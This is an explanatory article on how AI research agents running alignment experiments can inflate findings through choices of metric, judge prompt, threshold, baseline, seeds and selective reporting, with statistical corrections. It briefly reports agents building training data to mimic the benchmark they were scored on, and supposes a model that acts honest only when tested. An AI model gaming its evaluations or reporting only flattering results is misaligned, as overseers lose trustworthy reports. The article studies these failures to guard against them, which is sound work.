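# Metric choice and selective reporting when AI research agents design their own alignment experiments

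## Background: alignment measures, hidden choices and Goodhart's law

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Much of it consists of experiments in which researchers change how a model is trained, measure its behaviour before and after, and report the difference. AI systems now do much of this work. A research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and reports experiments with little or no human direction. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that repeatedly proposed ideas and ran experiments on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to try to reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception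 and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent reads the literature, proposes a training method, trains a small open model for about half an hour and receives a score from a separate evaluator. It repeats this cycle for up to 48 hours.

An alignment measure is a number meant to show how safe or well-behaved a model is. One example is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. A researcher might collect 200 requests that the model should refuse, give it each one, and have a second model judge whether each answer is a refusal. If the second model counts 170 refusals, the measure is 85%. Developers routinely run tests in this area. For example, Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, through a standard set of evaluations that covers requests related to Anthropic's usage policy.

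The 85% depends on choices that the number does not show, such as which 200 requests to use and whether an answer that opens with an apology and then gives half the recipe counts as a refusal. A model that refuses everything, including harmless questions, scores 100%. In its summary of the work by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic mentions the danger that safety training might make models refuse more tasks and so become less useful. The study therefore excluded any method that significantly lowered a model's scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

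### An agent that designs its own test

Suppose a safety team asks a research agent whether a new training method makes a model less deceptive. Call this the deception experiment. The team supplies the method, the model and the computing time, and leaves the rest to the agent, which has to settle at least four things:

- The metric. The agent can count how often the model says something false under pressure, or how often it obeys an instruction to lie.
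- The threshold. If a judge model grades each answer from 1 to 10 for deceptiveness, some grade has to mark the point where an answer counts as deceptive.
- The split. Some questions serve for trying things out and others for the final count, and the agent decides which.
- The baseline. The comparison can be with the untouched model, or with the same model after an equal amount of neutral training.

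An analysis path is one complete set of such choices. Even with two options for each of the four choices, there are 16 paths, and a reader could defend any of them.

The choice of metric alone can determine an experiment's result. Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as two different mechanisms, and warn that a fix for one may not work for the other. Their own deception run is the nearest real counterpart to the deception experiment. One large difference is that people chose the benchmarks and scoring rule in their run, and the agents searched only for training methods. The score combined three parts of MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will say something it knows is false when pressured. Chen and colleagues hid another benchmark, DeceptionBench, from the agents and used it as a check. The best method closed 82% of the gap between the untrained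 model's score and a perfect one. In the deception experiment, nobody has fixed the benchmarks or scoring rule, so an equally high score could come from a better model or from more favorable measurement choices.

### Researcher degrees of freedom and p-hacking

Psychologists ran into this problem first. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the defensible choices researchers can make when designing, analysing and reporting a study, such as whether to collect more data, which observations to drop and which measures to combine. They reviewed roughly 30 articles and found that the cut-offs for discarding slow responses in reaction-time experiments ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of those cut-offs is necessarily wrong, so a researcher who prefers the result at 2,000 milliseconds can always justify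 that choice.

Hidden choices raise the false-positive rate through multiple comparisons. A significance test with a 5% threshold will make a training method that has no effect appear to work in about one experiment out of twenty. If a researcher runs *k* independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 14% for three tests and 56% for sixteen. Real analyses of one data set overlap, so the true figure is usually lower. Simmons and colleagues estimated it by simulating 15,000 samples of pure noise, each with two groups of 20 observations and two outcome measures correlated at 0.5. They tested each measure and then the average of the two. At least one of the three tests was significant in 9.5% of the samples, so the choice of metric alone nearly doubled the false-positive rate. When the simulated researcher could also add observations after a non-significant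 result, control for gender and drop one of three conditions, the rate rose to 60.7%.

They then did it with real people. Using freedoms of this kind they "showed" that students who had listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than students who had heard another song, with *p* = 0.040. (The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect.)

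Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018), in *False-Positive Citations*, use the later term p-hacking for running many analyses on the same data and reporting only the significant ones. They recall that researchers, including themselves, freely admitted to this and thought it about as wrong as jaywalking. Their 2011 explanation is that the right choice is ambiguous and the researcher wants a finding, which does not require bad faith. An agent told to find a method that works, and scored on whether it does, is in much the same position.

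Time and money do less to limit how many variants an AI agent can try than they do for a human researcher. Every extra condition in a psychology experiment requires more participants, money and weeks of work. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that when the subjects are AI systems, another configuration takes seconds and costs pennies, while the experimenter still has to choose the prompt, the model version, the rule for reading answers and the metric. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, measured the time and cost of analysis, though their agents worked on social-science and health data, not on alignment. One agent fitted a hundred models and wrote a final report in about 15 minutes, for about $1.68.

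### One analysis is enough

An agent that runs only one analysis can still have a multiple-comparisons problem. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue this about human researchers in *The garden of forking paths*. Let *y* be the data, φ the set of analysis choices and *T* the test. A researcher who settles φ beforehand computes *T*(*y*; φ). One who fishes for a result computes *T* for many values of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think most researchers instead compute one test, *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), in which the choices depend on the data. If the data had come out differently, a different analysis would have seemed just as reasonable.

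In the deception experiment, the agent might train the model and find that deception fell on factual questions but not on requests to write disinformation. It might then reason that a judge model can grade factual questions more reliably, run one test on those, and report the result. That reasoning is sound, but if deception had instead fallen on the disinformation requests, the agent could have chosen those just as soundly because they are closer to real misuse.

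Suppose, as a simple case, that the training method does nothing, the two sets of questions are equally large and independent, and the agent always tests only the set with the larger drop. Its one test is significant whenever a test of either set would have been, so at the 5% significance level the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. An agent that tests both sets and keeps the better result has the same rate.

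People find this hard to accept because it counts analyses that nobody ran against a study. Gelman and Loken concede that this looks unfair, but reply that it follows from the definition of a *p*-value, which depends on other data sets that might have turned up. Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, puts their argument in terms of replications: a new sample could lead the researcher to a different analysis, which counts as an additional test. A researcher can still insist that the analysis would have been the same whatever the data, but Gelman and Loken doubt it. Their best evidence is a pair of 2013 papers in one psychology journal on how the menstrual cycle affects women's behaviour. One compared days 6 to 14 with all other days, while the other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and dropped the rest. Both found significant effects, and neither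 had registered its choice of days in advance. The argument usually stops there for human researchers because nobody can rerun the past, but anyone who has an AI agent can start it again on different data and see which analysis it picks.

How much this matters depends on how noisy the results are. Gelman and Loken say that forking paths would not be a huge problem given large effects, large samples and precise measurement. Alignment benchmarks are often not large. The ones Chen and colleagues selected have around 200 test examples on average, and a share near 50% measured on 200 examples has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. With that much noise, a few flexible analysis choices could easily produce a claimed gain of four points, though probably not one that takes a model most of the way to a perfect score.

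To remedy this, psychologists adopted preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses, measures and analysis rules before they can see the results. In Gelman and Loken's notation, this replaces φ(*y*) with a fixed φ.

### Goodhart's law

Agents may pick a measure to suit the result, but an older worry applies even to measures chosen honestly and carefully. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure further is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it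 does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the measure and the goal disagree by a very large amount.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which the link between a measure and a goal breaks.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting on an imperfect measure also selects on its errors. In a simple model, the measure *M* is the goal *G* plus random noise, so the top scorer is likely to be both good and lucky. If *G* and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, a training method that scores 10 points above average is expected to be only 5 points better than average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this effect in their own results. The agents' best score is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is biased upwards.

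Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure takes an extreme value at which its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary models, a higher refusal rate may go with safer behaviour, but a model that reaches 100% may be one that also refuses harmless requests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the change is sudden.

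Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure and a goal move together but the measure doesn't cause the goal, so acting on the measure can break the link between them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example involving reward models, which learn to predict how highly people will rate an answer. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may learn to favour length, and optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

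In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals acts to undermine the measure. One example would be a model that recognises a deception test, answers honestly there and lies elsewhere. The research agent can also be the adversary. In 2022 the *Scaling Laws* paper left this variant aside because its models were too weak for such strategies. By August 2026, Chen and colleagues had caught agents building training data to imitate the benchmark on which they would be scored, in 10 of 1,601 attempts.

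The post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use, and that its regressional variant does not feel like anything the original law was about. That seems right as history, but the regressional variant is still useful for experiments because it covers both choosing among measures and choosing among models. An agent that computes sixteen measures of one model and reports the best is selecting partly on noise, and so is an agent that trains 150 models and reports the best of them on a single measure. Writing the measure down in advance prevents the first kind of selection but not the second, and it lets anyone who can read the plan, including the research agent, know which number will count.

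## Listing the choices open to an agent in an alignment experiment

Nobody can fix a choice in advance without knowing that it exists, so the first step is to list the choices. The easiest way is to start from the sentence that the research agent will report and work backwards. In the deception experiment, that sentence might be "the new method cut deceptive answers from 50% to 30%". The 30% is a count of answers above some cut-off on a judge model's grades. The grades depend on the judge and the wording of its prompt, and the answers depend on the questions and the random seed used in training. The cut-off, judge, prompt wording, questions and seed are all choices to list. The 50% depends on its own set of choices, which are easy to forget.

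For each choice point, whoever sets up the experiment records the options a competent reviewer would accept, the option chosen, the reason for it, and whether a person or the agent decides. A short trial on the unmodified model also helps, because it exposes cases nobody had thought of, such as an answer that is cut off. The trial also reveals the baseline score, so the rule for choosing a baseline has to be set beforehand.

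For the deception experiment, the list might look like this:

| Choice point | Defensible options | How the choice can flatter a result |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | False statements under pressure; obedience to an instruction to lie; the average grade | The agent reports the kind of lying that fell |
| Judge model and its prompt | A keyword rule, a trained classifier or a general model with a rubric, in any of several wordings | The judge overlooks the deception that remains |
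| Threshold | Any grade from about 3 to 8 out of 10 | The cut-off sits where the two models differ most |
| Dataset and subset | The whole benchmark; one category; only the questions a judge grades reliably | Categories without a gain drop out |
| Baseline | The untouched model; the model after neutral training; the best existing method | A weak comparison makes the gain look larger |
| Aggregation | Average over answers, questions or benchmarks; the worst benchmark; the share of runs that improved | One large gain hides several small losses |
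| Random seeds | One run; the average of five; every run shown | A lucky run stands for the method |
| Refused or malformed answers | Count as honest; count as deceptive; drop; ask again | A model that refuses more looks more honest |
| When to stop | After a fixed number of runs; after a fixed time; when the score levels off | The search ends on a high score |

With three options for each of the nine choices, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 analysis paths. Many of them would give nearly the same number, and only those that could change the conclusion are worth debating beforehand.

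### Cheap reruns and many options

Vaccaro has a longer catalogue for experiments in which AI systems replace human subjects. Its 31 entries, in seven groups, run from the choice of model to the final report. Several also belong on an alignment list. For example, an agent could allow the treated model more thinking tokens than the baseline model, or repeat only the questions that failed. The catalogue has no separate entry for the baseline or the judge model, which matter a great deal in alignment work, though Vaccaro's preregistration template does cover the judge.

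Machine-learning researchers have named some of the abuses. Baseline hacking means choosing weak methods to compare with, and baseline nerfing means tuning a rival method less carefully than one's own. Subset hacking means cutting down a benchmark until one's own method wins. A golden seed is the best of many random seeds.

Vaccaro argues that easy reruns become dangerous when researchers also have many options to choose from. Ordinary benchmark tests are easy to repeat too, but a fixed test set and a standard metric leave less to choose. Experiments on AI agents lack those limits, and the abandoned versions don't appear in the published paper. The argument seems right about agents but seems to overstate how much benchmarks limit choice, since a safety benchmark can fix every question and still let researchers choose the judge's prompt.

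To show how widely results can vary, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to shift towards a number seen just before. Nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers make 2,430 specifications. On the index used, 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from strongly negative, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could choose among the 84 possible sets of three models and truthfully report that all three show human-like anchoring, which readers would take for a robustness check.

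Some of that spread is surely real, because models and questions probably differ in how much anchoring they produce. Only one of the six things varied, the outlier rule, is an analysis choice in the narrow sense. Vaccaro calls the exercise illustrative. It also concerns general behaviour, so it leaves open whether safety scores vary as much with such choices.

### The judge and its prompt

The cleanest measurement for safety scores comes from *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026), which changed only the judge model's prompt. Six models each gave one answer to each of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every answer under 12 prompts. The prompts asked for either a claim-by-claim check or one overall verdict, with or without an expert persona for the judge. Each of the four combinations came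 in three wordings, and all 12 prompts used the same definition of harm.

DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and wording alone accounted for most of that range. Among prompts with a persona and a claim-by-claim check, the rate was 13.3% when the prompt called the judge "an expert in AI safety assessment" and 33.3% when it called it "a seasoned content safety specialist". The rate varied by an average of 13.4 points across the six models, but by only 2.1 points for GPT-4.1.

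The choice of prompt can decide a close comparison even when an agent uses the same prompt for the baseline and the treated model. Under one of Zhang's 12 prompts, GLM-5 had a higher rate of harmful answers than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (7.9% to 5.8%), and under another it had a lower rate (15.0% to 16.8%). DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe model under all 12.

The size of the change also depended on the kind of request. On copyright, where people can disagree about whether a paraphrase does any harm, the rate moved by up to 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in the other six categories. Reasonable people also judge deception differently, so it may behave more like copyright than like cybercrime. Zhang had no human labels, so could not tell which of the 12 prompts was the most accurate.

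Changing the type of judge can distort results more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared eight jailbreak methods, ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse, on 50 requests and three small open models. One method succeeded 96.0% of the time under a keyword rule, 62.7% under a trained classifier and 2.7% under a language model with a detailed rubric. It ranked first under the keyword rule and the classifier, and last under the rubric. The keyword rule counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the answers from one model, they found that 31 only repeated the request.

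Judges can also disagree because they measure different things under one name. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three ways of judging whether a model's written reasoning acknowledges the influence of a hint planted in the question, using 10,276 cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. A set of text patterns found acknowledgment in 74.4% of cases, the same patterns backed by a panel of three language models in 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 69.7%. For hints that exploited the model's tendency to agree with someone, the panel's figure was 97.3% and Sonnet's was 53.9%. If the reasoning mentions that a professor suggested answer B and then works through the chemistry to B, the text patterns count the hint as acknowledged. Sonnet does not, because the reasoning never gives the hint as grounds for the answer. Both readings are defensible.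 One model ranks first of 12 under the panel and seventh under Sonnet. The metric line of the list therefore needs a definition with borderline examples, because "faithfulness" or "deception" alone is too vague.

Some disagreement is plain error, and its effect can be calculated. If *a* is the true share of harmful answers, *s* the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, the expected measured rate is *as* + (1 − *a*)*f*. The judge ensemble in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the best of those tested, passed 16.4% of hazardous answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With those error rates, a model that gives harmful answers 10% of the time would have a measured rate of 42%, and a treatment that halved the true rate would lower the measured rate only to 40%. The benchmark therefore grades systems against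 a fixed reference and warns readers not to treat the absolute rates as precise.

A fixed reference cannot help if the treatment changes the judge's errors. Suppose the treated model wrote in a plainer style, and the judge therefore wrongly flagged 30% of its harmless answers instead of 37.9%. The measured rate would fall from 42% to 35% with no change in harm. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes the general problem of a judge that errs at different rates on different systems. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that many published gains in attacks and defences may come from judge error.

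The remedy is to check the judge against human labels before the run. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), human annotators labelled 320 answers without knowing which condition each came from. The judge caught 85.1% of the answers they called misaligned and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the rest. At those rates, a fall in the share of misaligned answers from 10% to 5% would be measured as a fall from 9.5% to 5.3%.

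### Where the threshold falls

In a constructed example of how a threshold can affect results, a judge gives a harm score from 1 to 10 to each of 100 answers from a base model and 100 from a treated model.

| An answer counts as harmful at | Base model | Treated model | The treatment looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 60 | 62 | slightly harmful |
| 5 or more | 50 | 30 | strong |
| 8 or more | 20 | 18 | negligible |

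All three cut-offs are reasonable, and the scores between them explain the pattern. The base model has 30 answers scoring 5 to 7 and the treated model has 12, while answers scoring 3 or 4 rise from 10 to 32. So the treatment turned moderately harmful answers into mildly harmful ones and left the worst almost unchanged. If an agent reports only the middle row, its report is accurate, but readers cannot tell that mildly harmful answers increased or that the worst ones barely changed.

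Something similar happened in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), a real experiment on training methods that make a model agree with itself across different samples or phrasings. Africa and Mani applied these methods to models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. One type of misbehaviour was emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and scores below 30 counted as misaligned. When Africa and Mani recalculated the results with other cut-offs, the average change in misaligned answers was −1.6 points at a cut-off of 20, −4.3 at 30 and −6.7 at 40. Misalignment fell in at least 96% of the 75 runs at every cut-off, but the size of the average drop varied fourfold because here too the training mainly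 removed borderline answers.

In their results, a cut-off of 25 gives the same change as 30, and 35 the same as 40, probably because judges give some scores more often than others. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used a different judge that gave only about ten distinct scores, so a rate at a cut-off of 30 mostly counts how often the judge gave one particular score. "Below 30" and "30 or below" can therefore be quite different measures, and the list has to state which one is used.

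Africa and Mani had kept the raw scores, so they could test five cut-offs without running the judge again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for emergent misalignment, checks whether its ranking of models holds across a full grid of values for its two thresholds.

### What the result is compared with

Alignment studies often report a closed fraction, which is (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline), the share of the gap between the baseline and the best possible score that a method closes. In a second constructed example, a treated model scores 0.80 for honesty and the optimum is 1. If the baseline is the untreated model, which scores 0.40, the method closes 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 of the gap. If the baseline is the same model after an equal amount of neutral training, which scores 0.60, the closed fraction is 0.20/0.40 = 0.50. If the baseline is the best existing method, which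 scores 0.70, the closed fraction is 0.10/0.30 = 0.33. An agent can therefore report any of these three fractions for the same score, depending on which baseline it chooses.

Neutral training is the most important baseline to require. Africa and Mani trained one version of the model on its own plain answers, with no selection or agreement between samples. This alone cut reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, by 7.1 points. Three of the methods they studied cut it by only 1.5 to 2.8 points compared with the untreated model, and none of the three differed significantly from neutral training. A fourth method cut it by 27.7 points, clearly more than neutral training did.

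The same problem can make harm look larger. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports on models trained on two datasets of harmless personal preferences. Of their coherent answers, 5.9% counted as misaligned for one dataset and 4.5% for the other, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study that trained on deliberately misaligned code. An untouched model may score zero, as Nadaf's did in 400 answers. An agent that compared a maliciously trained model only with an untouched one would attribute to the malicious content an effect that harmless training can also produce.

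The baseline also affects how much each behaviour counts when researchers divide a change by the largest change possible from that baseline. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* divides each rise in misalignment by 1 minus the base model's rate. On that scale, a rise from 10% to 20% counts as 0.11 and a rise from 80% to 90% counts as 0.50. The benchmark publishes every base rate so that readers can check the denominators.

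A jailbreak method and its baseline also need the same number of tries. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2. By the rubric judge's scores, no request got a harmful answer in one try, but half got at least one in 100 tries. A jailbreak method that gets 100 tries per request should be compared with that 50% baseline.

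### Questions, averages and seeds

The choice of questions can affect the result more than the treatment does. Nadaf recounts that Betley and colleagues, in the study that discovered emergent misalignment, found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a preregistered set of 48. Both figures are correct, so Nadaf reports every rate with its question set.

The choice of how to average is less conspicuous. Nadaf got a misalignment rate of 27.7% by averaging over questions and 23.0% by averaging over answers from the same run. The two rates differ because the eight main questions had 50 answers each and the others only four, so the main questions dominate when every answer counts equally. An agent has a similar choice when averaging across benchmarks. If a method gains 30 points on one benchmark and loses 5 on each of two others, the mean change is a gain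 of nearly 7 points, but the median change is a loss of 5.

Which method looks best can depend on whether the agent reports how often a method reduces misbehaviour or by how much on average. For emergent misalignment, plain self-training in Africa and Mani's study reduced misbehaviour in 80% of runs, by 0.8 points on average. A method in which the model revises its own drafts did so in 76% of runs, by 5.3 points on average.

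Results can vary with the random seed, and a single run doesn't show by how much. Nadaf trained one model on the same insecure code with three seeds, and the misalignment rates were 5.2%, 4.2% and 2.2%. An agent that ran all three could report only the highest rate or only the lowest, which differ by more than a factor of two. The list should give the number of seeds and say that every run counts, including those that look broken.

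### Refusals, broken answers and stopping

Whether refusals are counted as harmless or dropped can determine whether a treatment appears to reduce harm. Suppose, as another constructed case, that a base model gives 18 harmful answers to 100 requests and refuses 5, while a treated model gives 14 harmful answers and refuses 30. The rate of harmful answers falls from 18% to 14% if refusals count as harmless, but rises from 18.9% to 20% if they are dropped. Africa and Mani counted 6,284 refusals as aligned, while *Conditional misalignment* (2026) drops answers that the judge marks as refusals. Refusals were only about 1% of all answers in Africa and Mani's data, so the rule hardly mattered there, but it would matter a great deal for a treatment that works by making models refuse.

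An experiment needs a rule for incoherent answers because a judge may score gibberish as misaligned. The usual rule is to score coherence separately and exclude answers below a minimum. *Conditional misalignment* counts an answer as misaligned only if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50, and one variant raises the coherence minimum to 99. It also publishes the order in which its filters run, which is worth copying. However, a coherence minimum can make a broken model look less misaligned. Nadaf pushed a model's internal activity towards a reckless persona with increasing force. The misalignment rate climbed to 45.4% and then fell to 5.4% at the next setting, where fewer than 5% of the answers were coherent. Reports should therefore give the share of coherent answers beside the misalignment rate.

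The same item on the list should include how the experimenter treats answers that the judge fails to grade. Zhang, for example, excluded the 4.6% of verdicts that software could not read. It should also include the length at which the experimenter cuts answers off, for which *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) finds no consistent standard.

The agent can choose a stopping rule for each question and for the whole search. On a single question, it may stop at the first harmful answer or collect a fixed number. Nguyen and colleagues found that one jailbreak method led another by 32 points under the original limits but trailed it by 50 when both could produce up to five candidate answers per request. The change also removed most of the first method's separate lines of search, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

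An agent's choice of which settings to try, and when to stop, can change its conclusion. Africa and Mani varied how many candidate answers one method chose from when it built its training data. With 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 candidates, reward hacking changed by −14.6, +9.8, +4.9, −7.3 and −9.8 points. An agent that tried only 1 candidate would report a clear success, and one that tried only 2 and 4 would report that the method does harm. Either could give a sensible reason for stopping, such as saving computing time. A rule that lists all five settings and requires a result for each would prevent both from stopping early.

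## Calculating how far selection inflates a reported result

Given a list of the choices open to a research agent, we can calculate how much selecting among them could inflate a reported result. Suppose the agent in the deception experiment can choose among four metrics, five thresholds, three splits and three baselines, which makes 4 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 180 analysis paths. Suppose also that the training method has no effect, and that the agent reports a success whenever a *p*-value falls below α = 0.05.

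Each test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α, so the chance of at least one false positive in *k* independent tests is 1 − (1 − α)^*k*. For 20 tests at α = 0.05, that is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. For 180 tests it is 99.99%, so about one experiment in 10,000 would give the agent no significant result to report.

Those figures count a significant rise in deception as well as a significant fall. An agent that wants a fall can use only half of the false positives, so α is effectively 0.025. The chance drops to 40% for 20 tests but is still 99% for 180.

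*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to AI systems that test many hypotheses. Two thousand tests overnight would produce about a hundred false findings even if every hypothesis were wrong. Those hypotheses may be largely unrelated, whereas the 180 paths all address one question with much the same data, so independence is a bad assumption for them.

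### Overlapping paths and shuffled labels

A path with a cut-off of 5 and a path with a cut-off of 6 count mostly the same answers as deceptive, so if one gives a false positive, the other probably does too. This overlap doesn't change the average number of false positives, which is 180 × 0.05 = 9 per experiment, but it concentrates them in fewer experiments. Some experiments have dozens and many have none, so the chance of at least one is lower. If all 180 paths were the same analysis, that chance would be 5%.

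Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment*, used medical data to measure the effect of overlap between tests. They tested whether oxygen levels during brain surgery affect later complications in 48 different ways. They kept the oxygen readings but replaced the outcomes with coin tosses, so no real effect was possible. At least one of the 48 tests was significant in about 70% of data sets with 100 operations and 76% of those with 3,000. The formula for independent tests gives 91.5%. The 48 overlapping tests were as likely to produce a false positive as 23 to 28 independent ones. Overlap therefore reduces the inflation, but most of it remains, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

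To find the figure for a particular experiment, one can shuffle the labels and rerun every path. Mandl and colleagues recommend a version called minP, after the smallest *p*-value. For the deception experiment it could work like this:

1. Run every path on the real data and note the smallest *p*-value.
2. For each question, toss a coin. On heads, swap the base model's graded answer with the treated model's. This removes any real difference between the models but keeps the questions, the judge's habits and the overlap between paths.
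3. Rerun every path on the swapped data and keep the smallest *p*-value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times.

The share of repeats in which the smallest *p*-value is below 0.05 estimates the false-positive rate of an agent that can choose any path. The share in which it is no higher than the one from the real data is an adjusted *p*-value. Mandl and colleagues give the example of a study that reported, with *p* = 0.0034, that women who ate breakfast cereal before pregnancy were more likely to conceive boys. The study had also tested many other foods, and when critics shuffled the babies' sexes and reran the tests, a *p*-value that small turned up about 28% of the time.

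The procedure takes very little compute if the agent has saved the raw grades, because the models don't need to answer any questions again. It also works for an agent that chooses its only analysis after looking at the data. In that case, the agent itself has to analyze many shuffled data sets, and the researcher counts how often it reports a success.

Mandl and colleagues point out that shuffling group labels makes the spread of the two groups equal, which a researcher may not want to assume. Baselines cause a similar problem in the deception experiment. Shuffling across all 180 paths would mix the treated model's answers with those of all three baselines, which assumes that the baselines are equally deceptive, and they probably aren't. It is easier to fix the baseline beforehand and shuffle within the remaining 60 paths.

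Swapping answers also tests only whether these two trained models differ, and the method might still fail with another random seed. Testing the method itself requires swapping whole training runs. With five runs of the method and five of neutral training, there are 252 ways to divide the ten runs into two groups of five, so the smallest possible *p*-value is about 0.004.

### The best of many noisy scores

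A false-positive rate measures how often luck produces a finding. The size of the lucky gain also matters, particularly when an agent tries many training methods and reports the best score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a pass rate as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the rate and *n* is the number of independent test items. For a pass rate of 50% on 500 items, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points.

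Suppose the agent tries 150 methods and every resulting model has a true honesty rate of 50%. Some models will score above 50% by luck, and the agent will report the highest score. The largest of 150 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.65 on average. With a standard error of 2.24 points, the reported score will therefore be about 2.65 × 2.24 = 5.9 points too high. In general, the expected inflation is the expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws times the standard error.

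| Methods tried | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Inflation with 200 items | With 500 items | With 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.1 points | 2.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 150 | 2.65 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 11.5 | 7.2 | 2.3 |

Much of the inflation comes from the first few methods. Going from 5 to 1,000 methods less than triples it, while using 25 times as many items cuts it to a fifth if the items are independent. Miller found that on one reading-comprehension test, where many questions concern the same passage, the true standard error was three times the naive estimate. A safety benchmark with ten rewordings of each request could have the same problem.

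The table also gives a rough check on published results. Chen and colleagues had roughly 150 scores on 200-example benchmarks. If all their methods had been equally good and the baseline had been 50%, luck would have closed about 19% of the gap to a perfect score (9.4 points out of 50). Their best method against deception closed 82% of the gap, so luck cannot explain most of that improvement. But if the baseline were 80%, the gap would be only 20 points, and luck alone could close more than a third of it.

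Both calculations assume the worst case, in which every method is equally good. When one method really is better, it often wins for that reason, and luck inflates the winning score less. The normal distribution also exaggerates the inflation when scores are close to 100%, since a model with a true honesty rate of 98% can gain at most two points by luck. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, tested this on sets of eight small classifiers with accuracies above 95%, scoring each classifier on a separate set of eight items. A normal model predicted an inflation of 7.6 to 7.9 points, but the actual inflation was 2.1 to 2.4. Many safety scores are that close to 100%, and for those, resampling the actual answers is better than using the table.

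*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) calls this kind of inflation the winner's curse. It distinguishes which candidate looked best on the items already tested from how well the search procedure's choice would do on fresh items. Readers of an agent's report usually want to know how the model would do on fresh items, but the top score measures performance on the tested ones.

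### When every method gets the same questions

The figure of 5.9 points is correct if the methods' errors are independent, as they would be if each method were tested on its own 500 questions. In practice an agent will probably test all 150 methods on the same questions. If those questions happen to be easy, every score is too high. This shared error is as likely to lower the scores as to raise them, and it does not affect the ranking, so picking the top scorer does not select for it. The inflation comes only from the error specific to each method. If the errors of any two scores have correlation ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which reduces it from 5.9 points to 4.2 when ρ is 0.5 and to 2.6 when ρ is 0.8.

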